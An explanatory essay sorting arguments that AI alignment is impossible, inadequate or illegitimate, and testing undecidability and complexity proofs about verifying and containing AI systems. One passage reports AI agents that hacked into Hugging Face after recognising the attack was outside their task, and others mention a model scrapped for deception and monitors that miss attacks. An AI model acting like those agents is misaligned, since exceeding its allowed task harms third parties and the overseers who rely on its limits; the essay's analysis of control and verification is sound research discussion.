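# Is AI alignment impossible, not yet good enough, or illegitimate? The arguments and the evidence each needs

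## Three kinds of criticism and three kinds of evidence

AI alignment is the work of making an AI system act as some specified people intend or value. It became a field of its own because developers train modern systems on examples and rewards instead of writing out their behaviour rule by rule, and training can produce something other than what the developers wanted. Critics object to alignment for several different reasons, but their objections often reach the public as the single claim that it is impossible.

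The word "impossible" appeared in October 2026 in the headline of an interview with Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible* quotes Russell as saying "I think it's about time" of OpenAI's decision to scrap a model that had proved deceptive in tests. A Ukrainian report of the interview, InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), gives his remarks more fully. According to Russell, people suppose that the only solution is to build machines that match us perfectly, know exactly what we want and help us get it, but that goal is out of reach. He also criticised what he calls the standard model of AI, in which a person fixes an objective and the machine pursues it. This worked for a laboratory robot that could only fetch visitors from the lift, but Russell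 argues that it fails for a powerful system in the open world because nobody can state the objective completely and correctly.

In the same interview, Russell asked for compulsory government certification of AI models before release. InternetUA's *Не сповільнювати, а сертифікувати* (2026) reported that he had made the case a month earlier, arguing that a new aircraft flies only once it has its airworthiness certificate, even if that takes more than a year. Someone who thought safe AI was impossible would have little reason to ask for certification, so Russell was probably making a different claim.

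### What a system can be aligned with

The answer depends first on the alignment target, which is what the system is supposed to be aligned with. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes six targets. These can conflict, as when a smoker who is trying to quit tells a shopping agent to buy the usual.

| Target | What the system does | What the shopping agent might do |
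|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What the person tells it to do | Buys the usual, cigarettes included |
| Expressed intentions | What the person means | Works out that "the usual" meant groceries |
| Revealed preferences | What the person's behaviour shows they prefer | Buys cigarettes, on the evidence of years of receipts |
| Informed preferences | What the person would want if rational and informed | Probably leaves the cigarettes out |
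| Interests | What is objectively best for the person | Leaves them out, whatever the person would say |
| Values | What it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines it | Also considers how the growers treat their workers |

The same packet of cigarettes counts as a success under two of these targets and a failure under most of the others. Gabriel finds a problem with each. Following instructions literally can produce results nobody wanted, as it did for King Midas and for an agent trained to maximise its score in a boat-racing game, which circled forever without finishing the race. Behaviour is weak evidence of preference, because many sets of goals would explain the same conduct and people who have had little often learn to want little. Aiming at one person's interests leaves out other people, since stealing may be in that person's interest. Gabriel favours values, in the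 form of principles that people with different moral beliefs could accept as fair, which raises the question of who has the right to choose them.

Researchers often skip this step. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, reviewed 172 papers and found that some gave no definition of alignment, while the definitions in the rest were diverse and often shallow. Their own definition makes alignment an ongoing process between people and machines. Because such a process has no end state, critics can't prove that one is unreachable, but nobody can say when a system has passed either. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, prefers to ask whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and what is given up to get there.

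### Impossible, inadequate, illegitimate

Critics who make the impossibility claim hold that nobody could ever achieve or verify alignment under a stated definition. Yao (2025) argues in *The Alignment Trap* that alignment is "not merely difficult" but rests on a logical contradiction.

The inadequacy claim is that current methods do not align AI systems well enough for the ways people now use them. Paul Christiano, who invented reinforcement learning from human feedback (training a model on people's ratings of its answers), is a good example. According to *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano thinks that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting humans control superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability. But he hopes that AI systems will find the solution themselves, so he does not think alignment is impossible.

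A third group of critics could accept that alignment works and still object. They claim that aligning AI, or the way companies do it, is illegitimate because it lacks rightful authority or wrongs someone. Rowson (2026), in *AGI*, calls the idea of entrusting the task to technology firms laughable. Degroot (2026), in *Alignment Cuts Both Ways*, wants AI aligned with human needs but adds that humanity should align itself with the needs of AI, which treats AI as having something at stake.

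A method-bound claim holds that one class of methods can never work but leaves other methods open. It falls between impossibility and inadequacy, and readers easily mistake it for one or the other. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) makes a mild claim of this kind. It argues that general principles do not determine how they apply to particular cases, so a developer who gives a model a list of principles leaves many decisions to the model's judgment. The paper's remedy is to study that judgment.

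Yao's argument also applies only to machine learning. Yao argues that developers use machine learning because they cannot write out every rule. To teach a rule safely, they need examples covering all of its boundaries, but to produce those examples they would have to know the rule in full, which they do not. Yao concludes in the body of the paper that "perfect AI safety through ML" is impossible, and lists new approaches to safety among the ways forward. Even this narrower claim depends heavily on the demand for complete examples. Nobody can write out the rule for recognising a cat either, yet machines learned to recognise cats from an incomplete set of pictures. They make occasional mistakes, so the claim of impossibility rests mostly on the word "perfect".

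Russell's remark contains two claims. The first, that machines will never match us perfectly and know exactly what we want, is an impossibility claim about a perfect standard. The second, that the fixed-objective model will fail, applies only to one method, and it is the one Russell argues for. Neither implies that nobody can build a safe system, and the comparison with aircraft suggests that it can be done, since aircraft do get certified.

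### Four choices inside one sentence

People who say "alignment is impossible" usually leave four choices unstated. The claim may be about every system or some system, and about building an aligned system or verifying that a system is aligned. The standard may be perfection or a stated error rate. "Impossible" may mean that it can never be done or that it can't be done in time. Of the sixteen combinations, these four come up often.

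| The claim in full | What would refute it |
|---|---|
| No single procedure can determine, for every AI system, whether it is perfectly aligned. | Such a procedure. Verifying one system, or a thousand, would not do it. |
| Nobody can ever build even one perfectly aligned system. | One such system, however modest. |
| Nobody can ever show that even one highly capable system fails less than once in a million uses. | One sound demonstration, for one such system. |
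| Nobody will know how to align a smarter-than-human system before somebody builds one. | The method arriving first, because research sped up or because development slowed down. |

The claim that nobody can build even one aligned system is the easiest to refute, unless the definition of "aligned" is demanding. Yao counts a policy (a rule that turns inputs into outputs) as perfectly safe if no output does harm, so a program that answers every question with a blank line passes. A critic therefore has to require usefulness as well as safety. Proving that safe policies have "measure zero" among all policies, as Yao sets out to do, would not establish the claim either. It would mean that a random draw has no chance of hitting one, but safe policies might still exist and be easy to find, as whole numbers are despite having measure zero on the number line.

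Error rates change the argument again. Yao defines the alignment error of a policy π as

ε(π) = μ({x : H(π(x)) > 0}),

where H measures the harm done by an output and μ the share of inputs on which there is any. Perfect alignment is ε = 0. If the bar is one in a million instead, ordinary statistics applies: about three million independent trials without a failure give 95% confidence that the true rate is below the bar. That is a lot of trials, but not an impossible number. The trials must resemble real use, however, and the system must behave under test as it behaves elsewhere, and a critic would do better to attack those two conditions than the arithmetic.

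Time matters most in the argument of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The Problem* (2024). The institute, a non-profit that campaigns for a halt to AI development, expects an unprecedented catastrophe if developers build smarter-than-human AI this decade. Without "this decade", the claim would be different and would need a different defence.

### Formal results, observations and normative arguments

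A formal result is a theorem, a conclusion proved from stated definitions and assumptions. Later observations cannot undo the proof, though they may show that an assumption does not fit the world. Yao, for example, assumes that the damage an AI system could do grows without limit as its capability grows, and that society tolerates a catastrophe less the greater the damage, as safety engineers already assume for dams and reactors. It follows that the permitted alignment error shrinks towards zero as capability grows, although a system of any finite capability is still allowed some error. Yao's proof depends on public tolerance behaving this way, but whether it does is an empirical question. Other theorems are conditional results because they rest on mathematical assumptions that nobody has proved.

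Experiments and incidents are observations of particular systems in particular conditions. Researchers choose the conditions of an experiment, while investigators have to reconstruct those of an incident afterwards. In 2026, OpenAI agents hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, called this a "misalignment incident" because the agents had recognised that the attack was outside their task and carried on. One agent gave its reason as "task impossible, peers doing it."

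Normative arguments concern what people ought to do, who may decide, and what people owe each other. They start from a moral premise and proceed largely by testing principles against cases. Gabriel, for example, uses theft to show that serving someone's interests is not always right. Facts matter to these arguments but cannot settle them. Gabriel relies on the distinction between facts and values to make this point. Even if a machine learned everything about what people choose, it could not infer from that whether they choose well. Someone who rejects a normative argument has to dispute a premise or produce a case that the principle gets wrong.

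### Sorting one critic's claims

Most critics mix these kinds of argument and evidence. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) separates them unusually clearly, which makes it a good paper to analyze. Großmann, of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, argues against the idea that alignment is a problem someone will solve once and for all, which is found even among those who want AI development stopped. Großmann claims that alignment is not well defined, not solvable, and not sufficient.

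Part of the argument that alignment is ill defined concerns hindsight. Suppose an AI system in 2000 had invented the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. The system would have been aligned with the intentions of the time. If Transformers later did severe harm, anyone who judges by consequences would have to relabel it as misaligned. Großmann proposes fixing the target in advance, as negligence law judges people by what they could have known. This is good advice about how to define alignment, but it hardly proves that no definition will work. The rest of the argument is that human values supply no unique, fixed target, because people disagree, change their minds, and may change them further under the influence of the systems they are judging.

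That impossibility claim applies only to one target, "human values". Großmann allows that the objection does not apply if the target is "uses only approved tools" instead. The normative question of who picks the target remains. Gabriel, writing later with Geoff Keeling, proposed principles that come out of a fair process. Großmann replies that this only moves the problem from finding the right values to defining fairness. He is right, but defining fairness may be easier, since people who agree on very little still accept the results of elections.

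Großmann claims less in the text than "not solvable" in the title suggests. "We do not argue that every alignment problem is unsolvable," he writes, and adds that developers can achieve narrow, well-specified objectives under restricted conditions. He denies that there can be a general guarantee across open-ended deployment. In terms of the four choices, this is a claim about complex systems in general, about building as well as verifying, to a standard close to perfection. He supports it with theorems and experiments. The theorems concern the worst case and bear on whether a general guarantee could exist. The experiments, on monitors that miss attacks and training that rewards the wrong behaviour, concern methods now in use, and taken alone they support only an inadequacy claim.

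Großmann argues that rare failures add up, in response to the claim that approximate alignment may be good enough. At one failure per million uses, a system used a hundred million times a day fails a hundred times a day. Whether that is tolerable depends on whether a failure is a rude answer or a recipe for a pathogen, and on whether one failure can set off others. Both depend on the particular use, so the argument does not show that alignment is impossible.

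The claim that alignment is not sufficient fits none of the three kinds. Someone who makes it grants that each system is aligned, and doesn't fault the methods or accuse anyone of overstepping. Großmann argues that "alignment does not compose", meaning systems that each meet their target can still add up to a harmful society. For example, one AI-written comment on a planning proposal is harmless, but a hundred thousand can overwhelm the office that has to read them. This claim needs its own name, insufficiency, because success in alignment would not answer it. Großmann still regards alignment as an important form of risk control, and wants investment in institutions alongside it.

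The idea behind the insufficiency claim is stronger than the experimental evidence for it. In one experiment, Shen and colleagues built teams of agents from models trained to follow the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its model Claude. The teams met business goals better than single agents did but scored worse on ethics. Großmann concedes that none of the studies he cites established that the individual agents were perfectly aligned, so inadequate alignment in each agent could explain the results.

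Predictive policing is a clearer case, which Großmann takes from Ensign and colleagues. Police record more crime where a model sends them, and the model learns from those records to send still more police to the same streets. This can happen even if every record is accurate. Yet LaCroix uses predictive policing as an example of misalignment, because arrest figures are a poor measure of crime and the people being watched have little say in correcting the model. The two writers disagree less about policing than about what the model should be aligned with. If the target is the police department's instructions, the model may be aligned and the harm is a separate problem. But the model was never aligned if the target includes the values of everyone it affects, and the critic must again ask how anyone could define such a target.

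## The case from undecidability

Even if people agreed on an alignment target and specified it precisely enough for a computer to apply, someone would still have to check whether a given AI system meets it. Several impossibility claims start from this problem and rely on old theorems about what one program can determine about another.

### The halting problem

Some programs finish and others run forever, and it can be very hard to tell which. For example, a program could search for a counterexample to Fermat's last theorem and stop when it finds one. Working out whether it would ever stop means working out whether the theorem is true, which took mathematicians more than 350 years.

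The halting problem is to find one procedure that always determines correctly whether any given program will finish on any given input. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed independently in 1936 that no such procedure exists. If there were one, H, someone could use it to write a program D that takes the text of a program, uses H to determine whether that program would finish when given its own text, and does the opposite. D would loop for ever if H output "finishes" and stop if H output "runs for ever". When D is given its own text, H's output is wrong either way, so H cannot exist.

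*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) compares H to a library catalogue that states whether each book will have a sequel. The catalogue's entry is wrong if an author looks it up and then does the opposite.

A yes-or-no question about programs, such as whether a given program will finish, is undecidable if no single algorithm answers it correctly for every program. Many individual cases are still easy. For example, a program that only prints "hello" will clearly finish.

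### From halting to harm

Now suppose that V is a universal verifier, a procedure that determines for any program whether it will ever do harm. Take any program P and any input x, and write a new program around them:

```
def test_case():
    run(P, x)
    do_harm()
```

Assume that P has no contact with the outside world while it runs, so that only the last line can hurt anyone. The proof then takes four steps.

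1. If P finishes on x, the computer reaches the last line and `test_case` does harm.
2. If P never finishes on x, the computer never reaches the last line and `test_case` is harmless.
3. V's verdict on `test_case` therefore reveals whether P finishes on x.
4. P and x could be anything, so V would solve the halting problem. Nothing does, so V does not exist.

The proof assumes nothing about how V works except that it is an algorithm. V might read the code, run it, or be a superintelligence.

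Henry Gordon Rice generalised this in 1953. By Rice's theorem, every property of what programs compute is undecidable if some programs have it and others lack it. The theorem doesn't apply to properties of a program's text, and anyone can check, for example, whether a program is longer than a hundred lines. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, gives the standard proof. It starts with a program that never answers any input. If that program lacks the property, some other program, Q, has it. For any program P and input x, we can build a program that first runs P on x and, if P finishes, answers every input as Q would. The new program has the property if P finishes and lacks it otherwise, so a procedure that detected the property would also detect whether P finishes on x. If the silent program has the property,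 as it would if the property were harmlessness, the same argument works with a Q that lacks it.

### Containing a superintelligence

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) applies this reasoning to a superintelligent machine. It defines containment as a strategy that stops the machine from acting when its program would harm humans and allows it to act otherwise. Such a strategy must determine whether a program R, given the state of the world D, will do harm. The paper proves, using a program like `test_case`, that no algorithm can determine this for every R and D.

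To connect arbitrary programs with a superintelligence, they assume that it must be able to simulate a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can run any program given to it as input. This assumption makes their argument stronger than it first appears. The interpreter that runs Python scripts is one fixed program, and its developers know every line of it, yet nobody has a method for determining which of all possible scripts will finish. If a superintelligence resembles the interpreter, its developers gain little by knowing exactly which program they built, because its behaviour across all possible inputs is still undecidable.

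The University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) replied the following month. Its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) accepts the theorem but disputes what follows from it. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. Likewise, engineers never face arbitrary programs, because they choose which program to build and can write it to be easier to check. CSER also rejects the assumption about universal simulation, because engineers could design an AI that does not run arbitrary subroutines. A person with pencil and paper could also work through any program, but people choose what to work through for reasons.

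CSER could have gone further, because even a system that runs arbitrary programs can be safe in a particular respect. A web browser runs scripts written by strangers. No general method can determine which of them will finish, but the browser gives them no access to the user's files, so we can know that they won't delete any without solving the halting problem. Browsers have bugs, but engineers can find and fix those. The proof requires that the program be able to take a harmful action after an arbitrary computation, and a good barrier makes that action unavailable. A barrier around a superintelligence would be much harder to specify, since almost any text could persuade its reader to do harm, but this is a serious engineering problem and not a consequence of Turing's theorem.

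The definition of containment is also strict, since it requires a controller that blocks every harmful run and no harmless ones. No theorem rules out a controller that is sound but not complete, meaning one that blocks every run it cannot prove harmless, even if some of those runs are in fact harmless. Many compilers, which translate programs into machine instructions, already work this way and reject some programs that would have run without error. The practical question is how many useful systems a cautious verifier would reject. Alfonseca and colleagues themselves say that in the best case the error rate would be "arbitrarily small, yet positive".

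They illustrate the difficulty with busy beavers. Among Turing machines with a given number of internal states, the busy beaver is the one that writes the most symbols before it stops. No algorithm can identify the busy beaver for every number of states, and in 2021 there were still about forty machines with only five states that researchers believed, but could not prove, would run for ever. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled all of them and confirmed that the record holder, found in 1989, was the five-state busy beaver. The general problem is still undecidable, but the collaborators solved the cases they cared about.

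### Building from verified parts

Melo and colleagues also prove that alignment is undecidable, using an adversarial model that runs the verifier on its own code and then does the opposite of what the verifier predicted. But they conclude that developers should stop trying to verify arbitrary models that are already built. Developers could instead start with a finite set of operations, each of which provably has the desired property and preserves it when combined with the others. They could compose infinitely many systems from those operations, all of which would have the property.

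The simplest design Melo and colleagues propose is a filter. A judge function checks the model's input and output, and if the output is unacceptable, the system gives a fixed harmless reply instead. Every output of the system therefore passes the judge, whatever model is inside, as long as the model always finishes. They also propose a counter for agents, which call a model repeatedly. The counter forces the system into a final state after a set number of steps.

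The guarantee is only as good as the function used to judge alignment. Melo and colleagues assume that someone has already written a function that captures what people want, and they call writing it the main difficulty in practice. Their worked example is a program that estimates how likely a picture is to show a cat, with its output clipped to lie between 0 and 1. That requirement is easy to specify, but nobody has written "gives no help to anyone making a pathogen" in a form that a computer can apply without error.

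Combining parts safely is also hard. An operation that reads a file and one that sends an email may each be harmless, but together they can leak a password. Someone would have to prove that the operations stay safe in every combination, which Melo and colleagues have not done for any realistic system. They state clearly that guaranteeing a system halts makes its alignment decidable in principle but does not make it aligned. Still, their modest examples are enough to refute the claim that nobody can build a provably aligned system.

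### From unverifiable to misaligned

In *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (*PNAS Nexus*, 2026), Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues make the much bolder claim that they have mathematically proved "the inevitability of misalignment". An earlier version, *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem* (2025), lays out the reasoning.

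Part of the argument comes from Kurt Gödel, who proved in 1931 that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. The paper argues that an AI capable of general intelligence will run into such statements and have to fall back on rules of thumb, with results nobody can predict. It adds that any constraints people impose from outside form a larger system with unprovable statements of its own, so no finite number of controls can make the AI fully predictable.

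The rest comes from the halting problem. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues describe an agent that simulates some program internally. Its outputs settle down if the program finishes and keep changing if it doesn't. Anyone who could determine, for every such agent, whether its outputs settle down could solve the halting problem. They conclude that the question is undecidable for this agent "and by extension, any LLM AI agent", meaning any agent built on a large language model.

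The extension is a mistake because the proof shows only that no procedure can judge every agent correctly when some agents have a halting problem built into them. It does not apply to an agent without one. Strictly speaking, a single yes-or-no question about a single agent is always decidable, because either a program that prints "yes" or one that prints "no" answers it correctly, even if nobody knows which.

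Settling down is also different from being aligned. An agent could settle into steady harm, or keep varying its replies for ever without doing any. The argument from Gödel has a similar gap, because the theorem doesn't connect unprovable statements about numbers with harm, and an AI that meets one can leave it alone. Unpredictable behaviour can still stay within known limits, as when a strong chess program makes a legal move that few people could have predicted.

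Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues regard full control as unattainable, so they propose an ecosystem of AI systems with different aims that keep one another in check. They ran ten ethical debates between models, with some participants assigned to provoke the rest, and analysed 1,029 comments. Models with openly available parameters changed their opinions more often than proprietary ones. This is evidence about how easily models sway each other in a debate, but it has no bearing on the theorem and falls far short of showing that a mixture of misaligned systems would be safe. In the 2025 version, they argue that the chance of every agent turning harmful at once falls exponentially as agents are added. That holds only if the agents fail independently, and the researchers themselves suggest that shared biases in training data make the models alike.

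### Systems that never make a false claim

In *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) prove that no system can be safe, trusted and an artificial general intelligence (AGI) at once, as they define those terms. A system is safe if it never makes a false claim, though it may answer "don't know". It is trusted if people assume that it is safe. It is an AGI if it has some chance of solving each problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

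Let A be the AI system, and let G be a program that calls A on G's own text. If A answers that G finishes, G loops forever. If A answers anything else, G stops. A safe A can never answer that G finishes, because G would then loop and the answer would be false. So A answers something else, and G stops. Anyone who trusts A can follow this short proof that G finishes, but A cannot state the conclusion without being wrong. A human can therefore solve a problem that A can't, so A is not AGI. This version assumes that A always gives an answer, but Panigrahy and Sharan also prove the result without that assumption.

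The proof is correct, but the human beats A only because the puzzle is about A. The same puzzle can be written about Alice, a careful mathematician, using a program that loops forever if Alice says that it finishes, and finishes otherwise. Her colleagues can see that the program will finish, but Alice would be wrong if she said so. By this standard, no reliable person matches everyone else at everything either. Panigrahy and Sharan say that they do not aim to show that human reasoning is superior, and that a safe system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems.

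They also anticipate two simple objections. The first is that safety need not be perfect, so they relax it to mean that the system's stated probabilities are within 0.25 of the truth. For any such system that always finishes, there is a program that provably halts with probability at least 0.99 and on which the system declines to answer. The second is that real machines are finite. For any size T, they construct a finite network in which a safe system needs almost T steps to establish that no path leads from one point to another, while a person who trusts the system has a proof of fixed length. Assuming finite memory therefore does not avoid this theorem, though it does avoid Rice's. But all of these results concern questions that a safe system has to leave unanswered, at least for a time, which is a minor drawback for most purposes.

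### Systems that rewrite themselves

A verified system might later change its own code. Gumbau Mezquita models this with an update rule that turns each program into its successor. The rule must depend on what a program computes, not on how it is written, and must turn at least one safe program into an unsafe one. A program that never answers counts as unsafe and must remain unsafe after the update. Under these conditions, no algorithm can determine for every program whether the update preserves its status as safe or unsafe. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property of keeping the same status after the update, since this property depends on what a program computes and only some programs have it.

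Gumbau Mezquita concludes that nobody has an algorithm for certifying in advance that a system known to be safe will still be safe after its next update, unless the system has stopped changing. An example in the paper shows that this doesn't follow. In the example, a program is safe if it answers every input, and the update makes it answer at most one input, so no program is safe after the update. If a system is known to be safe now, it is therefore trivial to predict that the update will make it unsafe. The undecidable part is whether the system was safe before the update.

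Under other update rules, the prediction is undecidable. Suppose that "safe" means answering question 0 correctly, and that each update makes the system answer question 0 as it used to answer question 1. Today's certificate then gives no information about question 1, and the system might never finish answering it. So the claim holds only for some update rules, and developers may be able to choose the rule. Gumbau Mezquita agrees that the theorem need not apply if developers restrict updates to a small set of permitted changes, though the system would lose some capacity for self-improvement. Developers could also pause the system after each update and verify the new version before it runs. He objects that this takes time and that no general guarantee covers the new check. These are good reasons to expect difficulty, but they do not make the task impossible.

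The paper also classifies a system as narrow if it has stopped changing its behaviour. A system with fixed behaviour would be narrow in this sense even if it outperformed every human at every task. The conclusion that only narrow AI can be certified to stay safe is therefore partly true by definition.

### Finite machines

Turing's theorem is about machines with unlimited memory, so it may not apply to the models people use. A typical language model passes its input through a fixed number of layers to produce each word or piece of a word, and its answer has a length limit, so it always halts. It also takes in a limited amount of text at once. If that text amounts to L bits, there are 2^L possible inputs, and in principle a judge function could check the answer to every one. The alignment of such a model is therefore decidable, but there are too many inputs to check in practice. The next section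 covers this problem of computation.

Agents are closer to Turing's machines. An agent calls a model in a loop, stores its work in files, and may write and run its own programs, so nothing inside the model limits how long the whole system runs. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that such a loop can undo the guarantee. But the computer running the agent is still finite. If it has M bits of memory, it has at most 2^M states, so without new input it must stop or start repeating itself within 2^M steps. Melo and colleagues reply that checking one computer would take a much larger one, and checking that would take a larger one still. They are right, but this argument too is about the computing resources that checking requires.

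Gumbau Mezquita tries to answer the objection that undecidability does not apply to finite machines, using a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950. The theorem concerns first-order logic, the standard formal language for statements about "every" and "some". No algorithm can determine, for every sentence of this language, whether it is true in all finite structures, where a structure is a set of objects with relations between them. The proof turns a program into a sentence that describes one complete run, with a grid of memory cells and moments, rules that link each moment to the next, and a moment at which the program halts. Some finite structure fits this description exactly when the program halts, so an algorithm that could settle all such sentences would solve the halting problem.

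Gumbau Mezquita concedes that exhaustive search can, in principle, verify a single fixed finite system. But he argues that this is not enough for AGI, because the guarantee must hold for every finite configuration the system might turn itself into.

This does not answer the point about finite machines, because "all finite configurations" includes computers larger than the galaxy. With any limit on size, only finitely many configurations remain, and the question is decidable again. Trakhtenbrot's theorem also rules out only a method that works for every sentence. Programmers can still prove particular sentences about all finite cases, such as that a sorting program correctly sorts lists of every length. And if verifiers can check one fixed system at one instant, they can check its successor before switching it on, though Gumbau Mezquita argues separately that they would lack the resources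 to do so. He also accepts that it is an empirical question whether a real system ever fails in the way his theorems allow.

### The theorem and the headlines

These papers share the result that no algorithm can correctly determine, in finite time and for every possible program, whether that program will ever do harm. The same is true of any other property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack.

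The public versions make stronger claims, each of which needs a further premise that the theorem does not supply. CSER complained that many popular summaries presented the 2021 paper as ruling out complex AI without unintended consequences. King's College London's *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development* (2026) announced the *PNAS Nexus* paper as an argument that "perfect AI alignment is mathematically impossible".

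| Claim | Premise it adds |
|---|---|
| "Superintelligence Cannot be Contained" (Alfonseca and colleagues) | A superintelligence must be able to run any program with harmful actions in reach, and containment may never block a harmless run. |
| "perfect AI alignment is mathematically impossible" (King's College London) | If no general method can verify AI systems, they must be misaligned. |
| "only Narrow AI can be certified safe forever" (Gumbau Mezquita) | A general system must be free to rewrite itself in any way at all. |

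The headline from King's College London conflicts with the theorem it is based on. Rice's theorem applies only to properties that some programs have. If no sufficiently powerful AI system could be aligned, a verifier for powerful systems would be easy to write, because it could answer "misaligned" every time and be right.

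## The case from the cost of checking

Trying every possible input would settle whether a finite machine is aligned. But even a prompt of forty eight-bit characters can take 2^320 forms, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Critics who accept that real machines are finite can therefore still argue that nobody will ever finish checking one.

### What NP-hard means

Computer scientists measure an algorithm's efficiency by how its running time grows with the size of the input, n. If the time grows like n² or n³, it is polynomial, and they call the algorithm tractable. If it grows like 2^n, it is exponential. For n = 100, a computer running a billion steps a second would finish n³ steps in a millisecond and 2^n steps in about forty trillion years.

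Some problems are hard to solve even though anyone can check a solution quickly. In the blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the theorist Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group means looking up 44,850 pairs, but nobody knows how to find such a group much faster than by trying every group of 300.

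P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems where every "yes" has a proof, such as a list of 300 names, that a computer can check in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP. An NP-hard problem that is also in NP, such as finding groups of mutual friends, is called NP-complete. Most researchers believe that P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved it. If they are right, no NP-hard problem has a polynomial-time algorithm.

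### Checking a neural network

Many neural networks are built from units called ReLUs. A ReLU leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative number into zero. If a and b are each 0 or 1, then ReLU(a + b − 1) is 1 when both are 1 and 0 otherwise, which is logical AND. Subtracting a from 1 gives NOT. A network can therefore compute any logical formula, and finding out whether some input makes it output 1 means finding out whether some combination of true and false values makes the formula true. This is the satisfiability problem, or SAT, which is NP-complete. In 2017 Katz and colleagues proved that checking even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete.

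Verifying that a network is safe means showing that it has no bad input. A single bad input is a short proof that a network is unsafe, but nobody knows of an equally short proof of safety that works for every safe network. Yao describes verifying safety as coNP-complete, the counterpart of NP-complete for questions about every input. A fast and exact verifier would also determine whether a network has a bad input, so it can exist only if P = NP. Gumbau Mezquita puts the worst case for a fixed finite system higher still, at PSPACE-hard, which means at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time.

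The difficulty of checking depends on the kind of network. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) points out that a network without ReLUs only adds and scales its inputs, so it is equivalent to one linear formula that a computer can check in polynomial time. Even these networks become hard to check if the verifier knows their parameters only to within some tolerance.

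NP-hardness is also a claim about the worst case. SAT is NP-complete, but engineers routinely solve large SAT problems that arise in practice. Fortnow notes in Computational Complexity that P ≠ NP is compatible with programs that work well on the problems we care about, and Großmann concedes the point.

*NP-Hard Lower Bound Complexity for Semantic Self-Verification* (2025) proves that a simplified version of checking one's own interpretation of a set of rules is NP-complete. It infers that a system that responds quickly to complex rules cannot be checking them completely, but this overlooks that the system might have been given an easy case. A better argument for critics is that developers choose frontier models for what they can do, so there is little reason to expect those models to be easy cases.

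### Agarwal's trilemma

Agarwal (2026) argues in *No Certificate for Alignment* that if alignment means behaving correctly on an open-ended range of inputs, no verifier can be at once sound (never passing a misaligned system), complete (never rejecting an aligned one) and tractable.

There are two arguments for the trilemma, and either one, if it works, is enough to establish it. The semantic barrier is that checking ReLU networks is NP-hard, and that Rice's theorem applies to systems that can run any program. The statistical barrier is that a tractable verifier can run only finitely many tests, and some misaligned system will give the same answers to those tests as an aligned one.

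Agarwal illustrates both with a classifier simple enough to check by hand. It takes a number x between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if x is above a threshold θ, and 0 otherwise. The classifier counts as aligned if it outputs 1 on at least 95% of inputs, which means θ must be at most 0.05. For example, a classifier with θ = 0.04 is aligned, but one with θ = 0.06 is not.

| Test input | Output if θ = 0.04 | Output if θ = 0.06 |
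|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.15 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.85 | 1 | 1 |

The two classifiers differ only on inputs above 0.04 and up to 0.06. If every test falls outside that range, the verifier has the same evidence about both, so it must either pass both, which would make it unsound, or reject both, which would make it incomplete.

More tests make the gaps smaller, and Agarwal calculates how much error must remain. The argument takes four steps.

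1. A set of n tests divides the line from 0 to 1 into n + 1 intervals. Their lengths add up to 1, so the longest is at least 1/(n + 1).
2. Suppose that the boundary between aligned and misaligned thresholds lies in the middle of that interval.
3. No test falls inside the interval, so all classifiers with thresholds there give identical answers. Those in the upper half are misaligned, so a sound verifier has to reject them all.
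4. It thereby rejects the aligned classifiers in the lower half too. That half has length at least ½ × 1/(n + 1) = 1/(2(n + 1)).

With nine tests, at 0.1, 0.2, ..., 0.9, each interval is 0.1 long. The boundary of 0.05 lies in the middle of the leftmost interval, and the bound is 1/(2 × 10) = 0.05. The verifier wrongly rejects every classifier with θ between 0 and 0.05, which in this example includes all the aligned classifiers.

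### Choosing better tests

Those nine tests are badly chosen, though. A tester who knows the boundary is 0.05 needs only one test, at 0.05. If the classifier outputs 1, θ is below 0.05 and the classifier is aligned. If it outputs 0, θ is 0.05 or more and the verifier rejects the classifier. The verifier can be wrong only by rejecting a classifier whose θ is exactly 0.05. Strictly speaking, that makes it incomplete, so the theorem still holds.

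The bound avoids this because Agarwal's proof fixes the tests first and then puts the boundary where they are least useful. Even then, a tester could choose each test based on the last result. If the classifier outputs 1 at 0.5, θ must be below 0.5, so the next test should be at 0.25. Each test halves the range that could contain θ, so nine tests narrow it to 1/512, or about 0.002. The verifier then wrongly rejects a range of at most that length, well below the supposed minimum of 0.05. The bound therefore holds only for tests chosen in advance.

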